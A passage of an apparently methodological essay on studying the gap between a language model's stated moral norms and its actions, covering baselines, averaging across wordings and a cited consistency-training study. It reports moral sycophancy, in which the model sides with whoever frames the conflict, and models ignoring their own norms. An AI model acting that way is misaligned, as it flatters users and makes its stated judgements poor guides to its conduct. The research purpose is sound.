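| Usually forbidden by the model | 42 | 11% | 18% | 7 points |
| Forbidden in at least 76 of 80 answers | 30 | 3% | 9% | 6 points |

The baseline shows that unstable answers could account for 11 of the 18 percentage points, so the 18% alone could exaggerate how often the model ignores its own norms. The remaining difference is almost as large for the stable norms, so unstable answers are a poor explanation for it. The baseline can't reveal a bias shared by all the wordings in a format, so the study should also report the same table for each format separately.

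The researcher has to choose the threshold of 76 before she sees the episodes. Otherwise she could pick whichever threshold gives the most striking gap. Hung fixed the analysis rules in the study's repository before collecting data. One rule was that the headline figure must always appear beside the result expected without any instrument effect. A gap study could adopt the same rule for its baseline.

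### Does averaging hide real differences?

Averaging over wordings could hide a norm that depends on context. Suppose a model always forbids deleting the backup under three wordings and always allows it under the other three. The average is 50%, even though the model answers consistently under each wording. The average also depends on the choice of wordings. *Evaluating the Moral Beliefs Encoded in LLMs* acknowledges that the analyst has to decide how much weight to give each question form, and that different weights can lead to different conclusions.

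That is a good reason not to publish only the average. The paper's separate measures of uncertainty within and between wordings show what the average conceals. If $p_w$ is the distribution of answers under wording $w$, $\bar p$ is the average distribution, $H$ is entropy and $D$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, then

$$H(\bar p)=\frac{1}{W}\sum_{w}H(p_w)+\frac{1}{W}\sum_{w}D(p_w\,\|\,\bar p)$$

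The first term on the right is the average uncertainty within a wording, and the second is the disagreement between wordings. For the model split three to three, the first term is 0 bits and the second is 1 bit.

The researcher then has to look at which wordings produce different answers. If the model's answers forbid the deletion under the three wordings where "yes" forbids it and allow it under the other three, the model has answered "yes" to all six. If they allow the deletion whenever the wording contains "authority", the model may interpret that word differently from the people who checked the wordings.

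Answers to questions that differ in their facts shouldn't be averaged together. The existence of a newer copy is a reason to treat the case differently, so "delete the backup when a newer copy exists" should be a separate norm with its own 120 answers and its own episodes. It is harder to decide whether to average across viewpoints. Many verdicts in the Reddit study stayed the same under every trivial edit but changed with the viewpoint, so they would have looked stable if only the phrasing had varied. "Are you allowed to delete the backup?" is closer to the situation an agent faces than a question about some other agent. But we don't know which answer better predicts what the model will do, so it seems best to ask both questions and report the answers separately.

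### Making the model more consistent

Another proposal is to reduce the instability itself, by training the model or by adding examples to the prompt. De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet (2026) tested both in *Consistency Is Not Validity*. They trained Gemma-4 4B, a small open model from Google, on 156 moral dilemmas taken from four nineteenth-century novels. For each prompt, the model wrote eight arguments, then judged them in pairs, in both orders. Training rewarded the winning arguments. They also gave the untrained model four worked examples in its prompt, chosen either at random or to target a particular weakness.

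| | Untrained | Trained | Four random examples | Four targeted examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict flips when the options are reversed, ambiguous dilemmas | 14.3% | 6.6% | 4.3% | 2.1% |
| Clear dilemmas called irresolvable, out of 587 | 5 | 3 | 103 | 32 |
| Moral sycophancy | 45.3% | 44.0% | 48.8% | 26.8% |
| Acceptance of the user's framing | 5.2% | 7.5% | 81.4% | 29.0% |

Training more than halved the flips but barely changed moral sycophancy, in which the model sides with whichever party to a conflict is telling the story. Accuracy at picking the moral of a fable fell from 56.5% to 53.4%. The examples reduced flips further without any training, even when they were random, but they also made the model call more of the clear cases irresolvable and accept the user's framing far more often.

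The last column covers more than one improved prompt, because the option-order test used different targeted examples from the sycophancy and framing tests. The exact framing rates are also uncertain. The model scored its own replies, and when a larger model rescored them, the rates were 54.3% before training and 58.6% after, though the rates rose under both sets of scores.

Siding with both parties to a conflict is itself inconsistent, so the results also show that one kind of consistency can improve while another stays the same. The trained model became less consistent in a different task, comparing pairs of human-written arguments, where the share of judgements that flipped with the order rose from 29.9% to 38.5%. Some of the fall in verdict flips may also have little to do with option order. The model answered at a temperature of 0.7, so some verdicts would have changed if the same question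 had been repeated, and training that makes a model more decisive reduces those changes too.

De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues rewarded good arguments rather than consistent verdicts, so their study doesn't directly test training for consistency. They also used one small model and trained each configuration once, although two variants of the training gave a similar pattern. The paper is good evidence that a low flip rate doesn't guarantee sound judgement. But its measures of validity don't include whether the model acts on its verdicts, so it doesn't show how a more consistent model would behave as an agent.

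In a gap study, the norm question should include worked examples if the deployed agent's prompt contains them, and omit them otherwise. The researcher wants to measure the deployed model's answers, and putting four worked examples in the prompt may change those answers. Adding examples that the agent's prompt lacks would lower the flip rate, but the answers would come from a different configuration than the actions.
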